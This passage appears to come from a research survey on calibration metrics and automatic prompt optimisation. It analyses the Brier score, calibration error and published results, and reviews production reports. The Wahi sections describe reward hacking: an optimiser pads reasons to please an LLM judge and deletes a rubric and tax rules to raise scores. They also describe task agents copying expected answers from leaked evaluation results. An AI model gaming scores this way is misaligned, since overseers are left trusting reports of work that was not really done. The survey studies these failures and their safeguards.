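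### Scoring stated confidence

When a system reports a probability, the metric can use it directly. The Brier score is the average squared difference between stated confidence *cᵢ* and the result *yᵢ*, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better. If an answer's true chance of being right is *q*, its expected Brier score is

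$$q(1-c)^2 + (1-q)c^2 = (c-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

Only the first term depends on the stated confidence, and it is smallest when *c* = *q*, so honest reporting gives the best expected score. Statisticians call a measure with this property a proper scoring rule.

Expected calibration error (ECE) compares confidence with accuracy in groups. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) sorts answers into ten bins by confidence and calculates

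$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{10}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\big|$$

where *n_b* is the number of answers in bin *b*, acc(*b*) is their accuracy and conf(*b*) is their average confidence. If the system is right on 70% of the answers in a bin but reports 90% on average, that bin's gap is 0.2.

A system can get a perfect expected calibration error (ECE) without reporting honest probabilities for individual answers. Suppose it has a 90% chance of answering each of 50 easy questions correctly and a 30% chance on each of 50 hard ones. Reporting those probabilities gives an expected gap of zero between confidence and accuracy, but so does reporting 60% every time, because overall accuracy is 60%. The Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.15 for the honest reports and 0.24 for the constant one. An optimiser using ECE could settle on a constant report of 60%, which would not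 help the user decide which answers to check.

The Brier score has a loophole of its own. An answer that is certainly wrong, with 0% confidence, scores a perfect 0. A metric for optimisation therefore needs to reward right answers too, for example by subtracting the Brier term from accuracy. With equal weights and honest confidence, the expected score for each answer is

$$q - q(1-q) = q^2$$

which rises with the chance of being right. If the Brier term counts double, however, an honest answer with a 30% chance scores 0.30 − 0.42 = −0.12, worse than a deliberately wrong one.

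A calibration check also needs a rule for scoring replies that lack a confidence value. Excluding them would favour a prompt that makes the model refuse hard questions. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which uses four-choice questions, instead scores a refusal or unreadable reply as a random answer at 25% confidence.

### Optimising prompts for calibration

The wording of a confidence request can greatly affect calibration. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found that calibration sometimes differed drastically depending on whether the model was asked for its answer and confidence in one step or two. Optimising prompts could therefore improve calibration, but there is little direct evidence that it does. We found only one study that optimises prompts against a calibration score, and none that uses the abstention penalty.

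The one study that checks this is *Reflective Prompt Tuning through Language Model Function-Calling* (Fatahi Bayat, Aminnaseri and colleagues, 2026). Its optimiser, RPT, runs each prompt on the whole training set. An LLM then writes up to three diagnoses of each wrong answer, including whether the stated confidence was appropriate. RPT groups the diagnoses into recurring faults and gives the proposer a summary with the accuracy and Brier score. It also uses both measures to choose the final prompt.

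Fatahi Bayat and colleagues compared RPT with a version of GEPA that received confidence feedback. GPT-4.1 did the tasks in both cases. These are the results with GPT-5 as the proposer, and the last column is a yardstick calculated from the final task score:

| Task | Optimiser | Task score, % | Brier score | Brier score for always stating the average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | RPT | 55.5 → 68.4 | 0.438 → 0.241 | 0.216 |
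| HotpotQA | GEPA | 57.6 → 66.8 | 0.410 → 0.296 | 0.222 |
| LiveBench-Math | RPT | 58.1 → 70.5 | 0.347 → 0.174 | 0.208 |
| LiveBench-Math | GEPA | 40.1 → 42.2 | 0.543 → 0.519 | 0.244 |
| Formula (financial calculations) | RPT | 72.3 → 84.0 | 0.272 → 0.129 | 0.134 |
| Formula (financial calculations) | GEPA | 73.5 → 75.5 | 0.262 → 0.246 | 0.185 |

Every Brier score improved, partly because accuracy rose. A system that always claims 100% confidence has a Brier score equal to its error rate. On Formula, GEPA's final error rate was 24.5% and its Brier score was 0.246, so the score improved as expected from higher accuracy with no change in overconfidence.

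RPT did more than this. On HotpotQA, the starting prompt's Brier score was almost the same as its error rate, which suggests that GPT-4.1 claimed near-certainty on most questions. After optimisation, the Brier score was well below the error rate but still worse than the score for stating 68% every time, so the confidence values remained poor. On LiveBench-Math, RPT beat the equivalent score for stating a constant confidence, though that score is only approximate because the task score averages four kinds of problem.

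Any loss of accuracy from confidence feedback is hard to estimate. On LiveBench-Math and Formula, GEPA began from similar scores with and without the feedback. Averaged over four proposer models, the version with feedback finished about 2.0 and 1.4 points lower, respectively. On HotpotQA it finished 2.3 points higher, but it also started 11 points higher. The results have no error bars, and differences this small could easily be due to chance.

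RPT's results also don't isolate the effect of the confidence signal, because eleven of its twelve final task scores are identical in the main results and the confidence experiment. The two may share the same runs, or the Brier term may rarely have changed which prompt was selected.

*REHEARSE* (2025) addresses calibration by adding to the prompt rather than searching for better task instructions. The model plays rounds in which it states its confidence and a scoring rule determines its reward. Later prompts begin with a written summary of those rounds, which could help a model correct a habit such as claiming 95% confidence too often.

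Developers can also correct a model's stated confidence after the model has produced it. If answers at 90% confidence are right 70% of the time on separate data, a developer can treat 90% as 70%. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that three ways of prompting agents for confidence all gave figures above the actual success rate, but that the figures were still useful for ranking. Developers need to recheck the correction after every prompt change, because a new prompt can alter both accuracy and how the model reports confidence.

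### Evidence from weight training

Training the model's weights gives stronger results, and can change how the model reports confidence in ways that a prompt may not. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), training reduced ECE from 0.383 to 0.049 and the Brier score from 0.504 to 0.166, while accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. Stating the average accuracy as the confidence for every answer would have given a Brier score of about 0.23, so the trained model had also become better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

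*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) also trains model weights. According to *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), it rewards a model for giving a calibrated confidence score with its answer, but an outside rule usually still has to determine from that score whether to answer or abstain. Training a model to follow thresholds stated in the prompt has proved harder, and an earlier method failed to learn different behaviour for different thresholds.

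Training on the wrong reward can also make calibration worse. *Position* (2026) cites evidence that models are often overconfident and that reinforcement learning can make them more so. Even a reward that includes confidence may have little effect at first. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) explains that reinforcement learning can reinforce only the confidence values a model already produces, and a model that nearly always reports high confidence rarely produces others. The paper proposes training the model on a wider range of values first. A prompt optimiser can ask for a wider range directly, but the model still has to match each value to the right answers.

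## Reports from optimisation loops in production

Reports from working systems show which metric flaws arise on their own, whereas in laboratory tests researchers usually plant the flaw or know where to look for it. The reports seldom have the controls needed to measure how common these flaws are. The most detailed is Wahi's field report, *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, which covers several months of prompt optimisation in 2026 and, unlike his formal analysis, describes real runs.

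Wahi used ten test suites. Two cover commercial contracts, with 100 and 47 cases. Seven check documents against compliance policies, with 9 to 19 cases each. The tenth rates the quality of code in 54 software directories.

Each compliance case contains a human reviewer's decision on a clause, the text the reviewer flagged and a written reason. The metric scores these three parts separately, using an LLM judge for the reasons. In the contract cases, a judge also checks whether the output satisfies a written assertion. In the code suite, the optimiser rewrites the judge's own prompt to bring its ratings, from 1 to 5, closer to reference ratings.

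Wahi groups the failures into four classes: biased judges, faults in the metric or the code around it, wrong reference labels, and reward hacking. He counts eleven failures, although his catalogue has twelve entries.

### How five of the failures happened

In an early prototype of the code-quality loop, the optimiser replaced the judge's entire scoring rubric with a placeholder. Without a rubric, the judge returned prose that lacked the expected rating fields. The program couldn't read these replies, and its error handler silently filled in a 3 for every rating. The original judge had given many 4s and 5s, and a constant 3 was slightly closer to the human scores. The mean absolute error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the selection step kept the prompt without the rubric.

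An invented example shows how a broken prompt can win. If experts rate three directories 2, 3 and 4 and a judge rates them 4, 4 and 5, the judge is off by 1.33 points on average. A constant rating of 3 is off by only 0.67, although it can't tell the directories apart. Counting unreadable replies as failures would have stopped the broken prompt from winning.

In the second failure, the judge that compared the system's written reasons with the reviewers' gave a lot of weight to certain standard terms. The optimiser changed the prompt so that every reason began with a fixed preamble full of those terms, and the pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%. Wahi reports that the system's precision in finding defects did not change, but gives no figures for it.

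The size of the jump from 23.1% to 80.0% is also uncertain. If the cases came from one of the compliance suites, which all have fewer than 20 cases, 23.1% can only be 3 out of 13, while 80.0% must be 4 out of 5, 8 out of 10 or 12 out of 15. The two rates would then cover different numbers of cases.

A faulty label caused the third failure. A program converted reviewers' feedback into reference labels by looking for a particular string in the metadata. If the string was missing, the program labelled the clause as acceptable, even when the reviewer's comment described a violation. One agreement lacked tax clauses that its jurisdiction required but was labelled "compliant". The system correctly flagged the omission, but the judge, relying on the label, marked this as a false alarm. To correct this supposed error, the optimiser deleted the tax rules from the prompt, which raised the score but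 made the system worse at reviewing agreements.

Wrong answers in the feedback did little harm in Melcer and colleagues' experiments, perhaps because they did not point to any one instruction. This label, by contrast, contradicted a specific rule that the optimiser could remove. A held-out set might not have revealed the damage, because the program that produced this label could have mislabelled similar cases there too.

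The fourth failure was cheating by the agents doing the tasks, not by the optimiser. In early runs, the agents had access to a workspace that still contained results from previous evaluations. An agent would open the saved results, look up the expected answer to its current case and copy it word for word. One agent wrote in its reasoning, "We will output this exact string." These runs scored 100% on the 47-case contract suite and on five compliance suites. After Wahi removed the file tools and the saved results, the contract score fell to 68.1% and the compliance scores fell to between 35.3% and 88.9%.

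Part of that drop may come from the loss of the tools. At least one prompt told the agent to read a reference file before doing anything else, and four cases timed out when the agent had no tools to read it with. Adding an instruction not to call missing tools fixed two of them. The other two passed only after Wahi reworded the new instruction as an override and moved it above the instruction to read the file. The logs show agents copying answers, so there was a leak, but its exact effect on the scores is uncertain.

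Such a leak can also mislead an optimiser, because a prompt that makes the agent search its files will outscore one that doesn't. Three of the edits proposed in Wahi's loops contained instructions for the system to read files or run commands.

The fifth failure took marks away from correct answers. To check a quotation, the metric divided the number of words it shared with the reviewer's flagged text by the number of distinct words in the two together:

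$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

A quotation passed if *J* was at least 0.50. Suppose the reviewer flagged a provision of 30 different words and the system quoted only the 12 that mattered. *J* would be 12/30, or 0.40, so the quotation would fail. Human reviewers also quote only the operative sentence or shorten a long provision with an ellipsis. An optimiser could raise this score by telling the system to quote more boilerplate, which would not help it find faulty clauses.

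### Six rounds of judge calibration

Other failures came from how the judges weighed problems. In one contract case, the system flagged an illegal 36-month term with automatic renewal, but the judge failed it for not flagging a stray semicolon. The code judge was too lenient. It gave 4 out of 5 to a library that contained live passwords or keys and silently discarded errors, and it praised the error handling as defensive. It also gave a service that leaked memory under load a 4 for robustness, while the human expert gave it a 1.

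Wahi tried to bring the code judge closer to the reference ratings over six rounds:

| Round | Change to the judge's prompt | Exact matches out of 54 | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 25 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions | 24 | 0.69 |
| 3 | Score caps for memory leaks | 25 | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step verification | 24 | 0.65 |
| 5 | Score caps for unclosed event subscriptions | 23 | 0.72 |
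| 6 | Written reasons before the score, not after it | 28 | 0.57 |

He concludes that rewriting the rubric had stopped helping, but that having the model give its reasons before its score worked. Reasons written first can influence the score, whereas a model that gives its score first may then write reasons to justify it.

The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Wahi's headline gain of 9.3 percentage points compares round 6 with round 5, the worst of the six. Compared with the original rubric, the gain is three directories. Even if the new order corrected three ratings and made none worse, chance alone would produce a split that one-sided a quarter of the time. The lower average error also gives the result some support. Rounds 2 to 5 differ from the first by at most two directories, which is too little to show that better rubrics can't help.

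The reference ratings are also less independent than they look, because senior engineers rated only 15 of the 54 directories and a model tuned to match those engineers rated the other 39. In another of Wahi's failures, a judge prompt matched 80% of the ratings on a 15-directory tuning set but only 51.9% on all 54. He attributes the difference to overfitting. However, the tuning set was probably the 15 directories that the engineers rated. If so, the prompt matched about 41% of the model's ratings on the other 39, and some of the gap could reflect the change from human to model ratings.

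### Checks that an LLM reviewer cannot overrule

Wahi responded by dividing the work so that no component can both propose a change and apply it. One LLM, the Critic, diagnoses failures but may not write prompt text. A second, the Optimizer, drafts an edit, and a third, the Teacher, reviews it. None of the three has tools or file access. Only a fourth agent, the Orchestrator, can run the tests and apply an edit.

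Let *M(e)* be 1 if edit *e* passes a set of mechanical checks, and *T(e)* be 1 if the Teacher approves it. *R* is the pass rate on the training cases, *p* is the current prompt and *p* ⊕ *e* is the edited one. The loop keeps an edit only if

$$M(e) = T(e) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad R(p \oplus e) \ge R(p)$$

The mechanical checks run first, and the Teacher can't reverse a rejection. They limit an edit to one new example and normally two changed instructions. They also search for phrases that tell the system to read files or run commands, and confirm that the edited prompt still parses and specifies the same output format. The format check would catch an edit that changes the output from one JSON object to a list. In one of Wahi's runs, that change crashed the scoring script even though the answers were right.

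Whether a new rule is general or memorised is harder to check automatically. A contract-length limit taken from a published standard would remain correct if every test case changed, but the same limit inferred because three failing cases happened to exceed it might not. The two rules can have identical wording, so Wahi leaves this decision to the Teacher. The Teacher also rejects edits that copy about ten or more consecutive words from a training case.

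As another check, the loop splits each suite once into training and held-out cases, and never gives the held-out cases to the LLMs that diagnose, write and review edits. The Orchestrator reads only the overall pass rate on the held-out cases and logs a warning if training performance rises while held-out performance doesn't. Suites with fewer than 20 cases have no held-out set.

The last safeguard, a "canary" case, was discovered by accident. One case in the 47-case suite had a reference answer that treated a full stop in a standard preamble as a fatal violation. No honest analysis would produce that answer, so the agents that had read the saved results exposed the leak when they gave it. Wahi now adds canaries on purpose and investigates any perfect score. A canary can reveal a route to the answers that developers didn't know about. It would miss an agent that cheats only on other cases,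 and it doesn't protect against reasons padded to raise a judge's score. Developers also need to keep canaries out of the failures they send to the optimiser, or it will keep trying to write rules that make them pass.

The judge still influences the result under these rules. In the contract suites, *R* depends on an LLM judge, and in the compliance suites a judge still marks the reasons. The edit that added the standard vocabulary could have passed every mechanical check, since it might need only one changed instruction and no examples. It would also have raised *R* and probably the held-out score. Only the Teacher, another LLM, could have rejected it.

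### Thirteen rejections and one usable held-out set

Over about 50 iterations, Wahi logged 13 rejections or reversals:

| Reason | Number | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| The pass rate fell | 6 | One edit cut it from 88.9% to 33.3% |
| The edit told the system to use tools | 3 | Instructions to read files or run commands |
| The edit added too many examples | 2 | The Optimizer's own instructions allowed three, but the check allowed one |
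| A placeholder replaced the rubric | 1 | Elsewhere, Wahi writes that only a human audit caught this |
| The system passed a canary case | 1 | It had read the saved answers |

Wahi counts all 13 as corrupted or harmful changes that the gates prevented. Three are weak evidence for that, because the two edits with too many examples had followed the instructions given to the Optimizer, and a person caught the missing rubric. The six reversals are more convincing because those edits had already passed the mechanical checks and the Teacher. The most useful safeguard was therefore to rerun the tests and undo changes that made things worse. GEPA and most other optimisers already do something similar.

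Only the 100-case suite had a held-out set large enough to be informative. Its pass rate rose by 11.1 points (nine cases) on the 81 training cases and 10.5 points (two cases) on the 19 held-out cases. Wahi considers such similar gains unlikely to be a coincidence, but repeating an unchanged test typically moved the result by up to one case. The similar gains suggest that the prompt was not merely overfitted to the training cases, but an LLM judge marked both sets, so they are not evidence that lawyers would prefer its output. None of the safeguards rejected anything in that run, so it provides no evidence of whether they helped.

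In the same run, diagnosing failures, writing an edit and reviewing it took about 15,000 tokens, while running the test suite took about 45 million. A developer could add many mechanical checks without noticeably increasing the cost.

Wahi has no mechanical remedy for a judge that gives punctuation more weight than a serious legal fault, or for one that rejects a valid reason because the wording is unfamiliar. His score caps only partly correct for lenient judges. The search for tool instructions catches only phrases on its list. The Optimizer gets up to three attempts to satisfy the Teacher and retains the Teacher's earlier objections, so a draft accepted on the third attempt may only be more persuasive to the Teacher.

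The report covers one engineer's work with one family of models, and outsiders can't reproduce the results because the systems are private. Most results come from single runs on small suites, and there was no control group without the safeguards. The report is good evidence that these failures can happen, but much weaker evidence that the whole set of safeguards is necessary or effective.

### Gates can fail too

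Han and Kim tested two simpler gates in their controlled study of optimisation and citations. Neither met the standard they had set in advance on the question-answering tasks. The first gate rejected any optimised prompt that broke more requirements than the starting prompt on validation tasks. On HotpotQA, it rejected all 21 candidates and returned the starting prompt in all nine runs, largely because of the 200-token output limit, which had also distorted the citation results.

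Noise was another problem. In three HotpotQA runs, the starting prompt failed the gate by one or two tasks when the researchers retested it as a candidate. On SQuAD 2.0, the gate kept an optimised prompt in five of nine runs. Average exact match was 50% to 61% with the gate and 72% to 78% without it.

The second gate gave a score of zero to any output that broke a requirement. MIPROv2 made no progress under this gate on either HotpotQA or SQuAD 2.0. The starting prompt broke the format rule on more than 90% of tasks, so its gated score was about 5% on HotpotQA and zero on SQuAD 2.0. Even with a 1,024-token limit, the HotpotQA prompts that GEPA found under this gate scored 7 points lower than those it found without it, and TextGrad's scored 12 points lower.

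Checks on agents' actions can also be faulty. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), no gate had a significant effect after correction for multiple comparisons, and the strongest trend was in the wrong direction. The researchers traced one problem to how the verifier assembled its evidence when retail tools returned long outputs. They recommend testing a gate separately from the agent it checks.

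### Dropbox's relevance judge

Dropbox reports a more successful use of optimisation in Dash, its product for searching a company's files and messages and asking questions about them. An LLM judge rates a document's relevance to a query from 1 to 5, and Dropbox uses the ratings to train its search ranking. A small group of people first rates internal documents, and Dropbox tunes the judge to those ratings. The judge then labels hundreds of thousands or even millions of documents (Meyerzon, 2026, *Using LLMs to amplify human labeling and improve Dash search relevance*).

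The reviewers focus on cases where the judge and user behaviour disagree, such as documents that people clicked on but the judge rated low. Clicks are a biased measure of relevance, but they don't come from the judge, so they can expose errors that another LLM might share. Some errors come from missing context. At Dropbox, "diet sprite" is an internal performance management tool, and a judge without that information might interpret the name as a soft drink.

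*How we optimized Dash's relevance judge with DSPy* (Wang and Meyerzon, 2026) describes moving the judge from OpenAI's o3 to the cheaper gpt-oss-120b. The metric is the average squared difference between the judge's rating and the human rating, scaled from 0 to 100. GEPA reduced it from 8.83 to 4.86. If 100 represents a four-point error on every document, the typical error (the root mean square) fell from about 1.2 points to 0.9.

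The baseline was a hand-written prompt that had been tuned for o3 and performed worse on the new model. The gain therefore shows how well GEPA adapted the prompt, but not how GEPA compares with an engineer rewriting the prompt for the same model. Wang and Meyerzon estimate that the work would have taken one or two weeks by hand, instead of one or two days with GEPA. They don't report error bars or the size of a held-out set.

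GEPA also copied keywords, usernames and whole phrases from the training examples into the prompt, which helped on those examples but not on others. Some candidate prompts changed the rating scale to 1–3 or 1–4. Dropbox added instructions against both. For the o3 judge, which several systems already relied on, Dropbox let the optimiser choose only from a list of short rules based on human explanations of past errors. One rule lowers the rating of documents more than a year old unless they are clearly still useful.

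In a second experiment, with the small model gemma-3-12b, MIPROv2 cut the number of replies that a program could not read from 358 to 9 out of 856, and the error score fell from 46.88 to 17.26. Wang and Meyerzon count an unreadable reply as fully incorrect. If that means an error of 100, the readable replies had an average error of about 8.7 before optimisation and 16.4 afterwards, and the whole improvement in the score would have come from making more replies readable. The higher error among readable replies does not necessarily mean that the model's judgement became worse, because the documents it had previously failed to rate may have been harder. Readable replies are valuable in an automated pipeline, though Dropbox still found the model too weak for its most demanding uses.

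*How we used DSPy to turn AI evaluations into better responses* (Jumani and Meyerzon, 2026) describes how Dropbox then used optimised judges to improve its chat agent. People scored a sample of internal chats on criteria that included whether the evidence supported the answers, and Dropbox tuned the judges to match those scores. GEPA then tested new agent prompts on past chats, with the judges' scores and comments as feedback. After launch, incomplete answers fell by 26% and answers that missed a key part of the request fell by 13%.

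The average response also became 9.8% shorter, so the agent did not achieve this by writing more. Jumani and Meyerzon report significance tests but not who counted the incomplete answers. If the same judges did, the result could partly reflect adaptation to their preferences. A blind comparison by people who had not helped tune the judges would settle whether it does.

### Which results get published

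Companies have more reason to publish a success than a failed run. GEPA's *use cases* page collects results from organisations that adopted the optimiser, including Dropbox's figures. It attributes the improvement on gemma-3-12b to GEPA, although Dropbox's own table attributes it to MIPROv2. A list of successes can't show how often optimisation works, because it leaves out the teams that tried it and gave up. Wahi's catalogue is a selection of failures. He recorded them as he met them and warns against inferring how common each one is.

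Reports that compare several set-ups are more useful than a single before-and-after figure. Decagon's *optimizing gepa for production* draws on more than 19 ablation experiments with a model that classifies conversations, and reports that GEPA's effectiveness depends heavily on its configuration. A company that keeps the best of 19 configurations needs to measure the gain on new tasks, just as it would if an optimiser had picked the best of 19 prompts.
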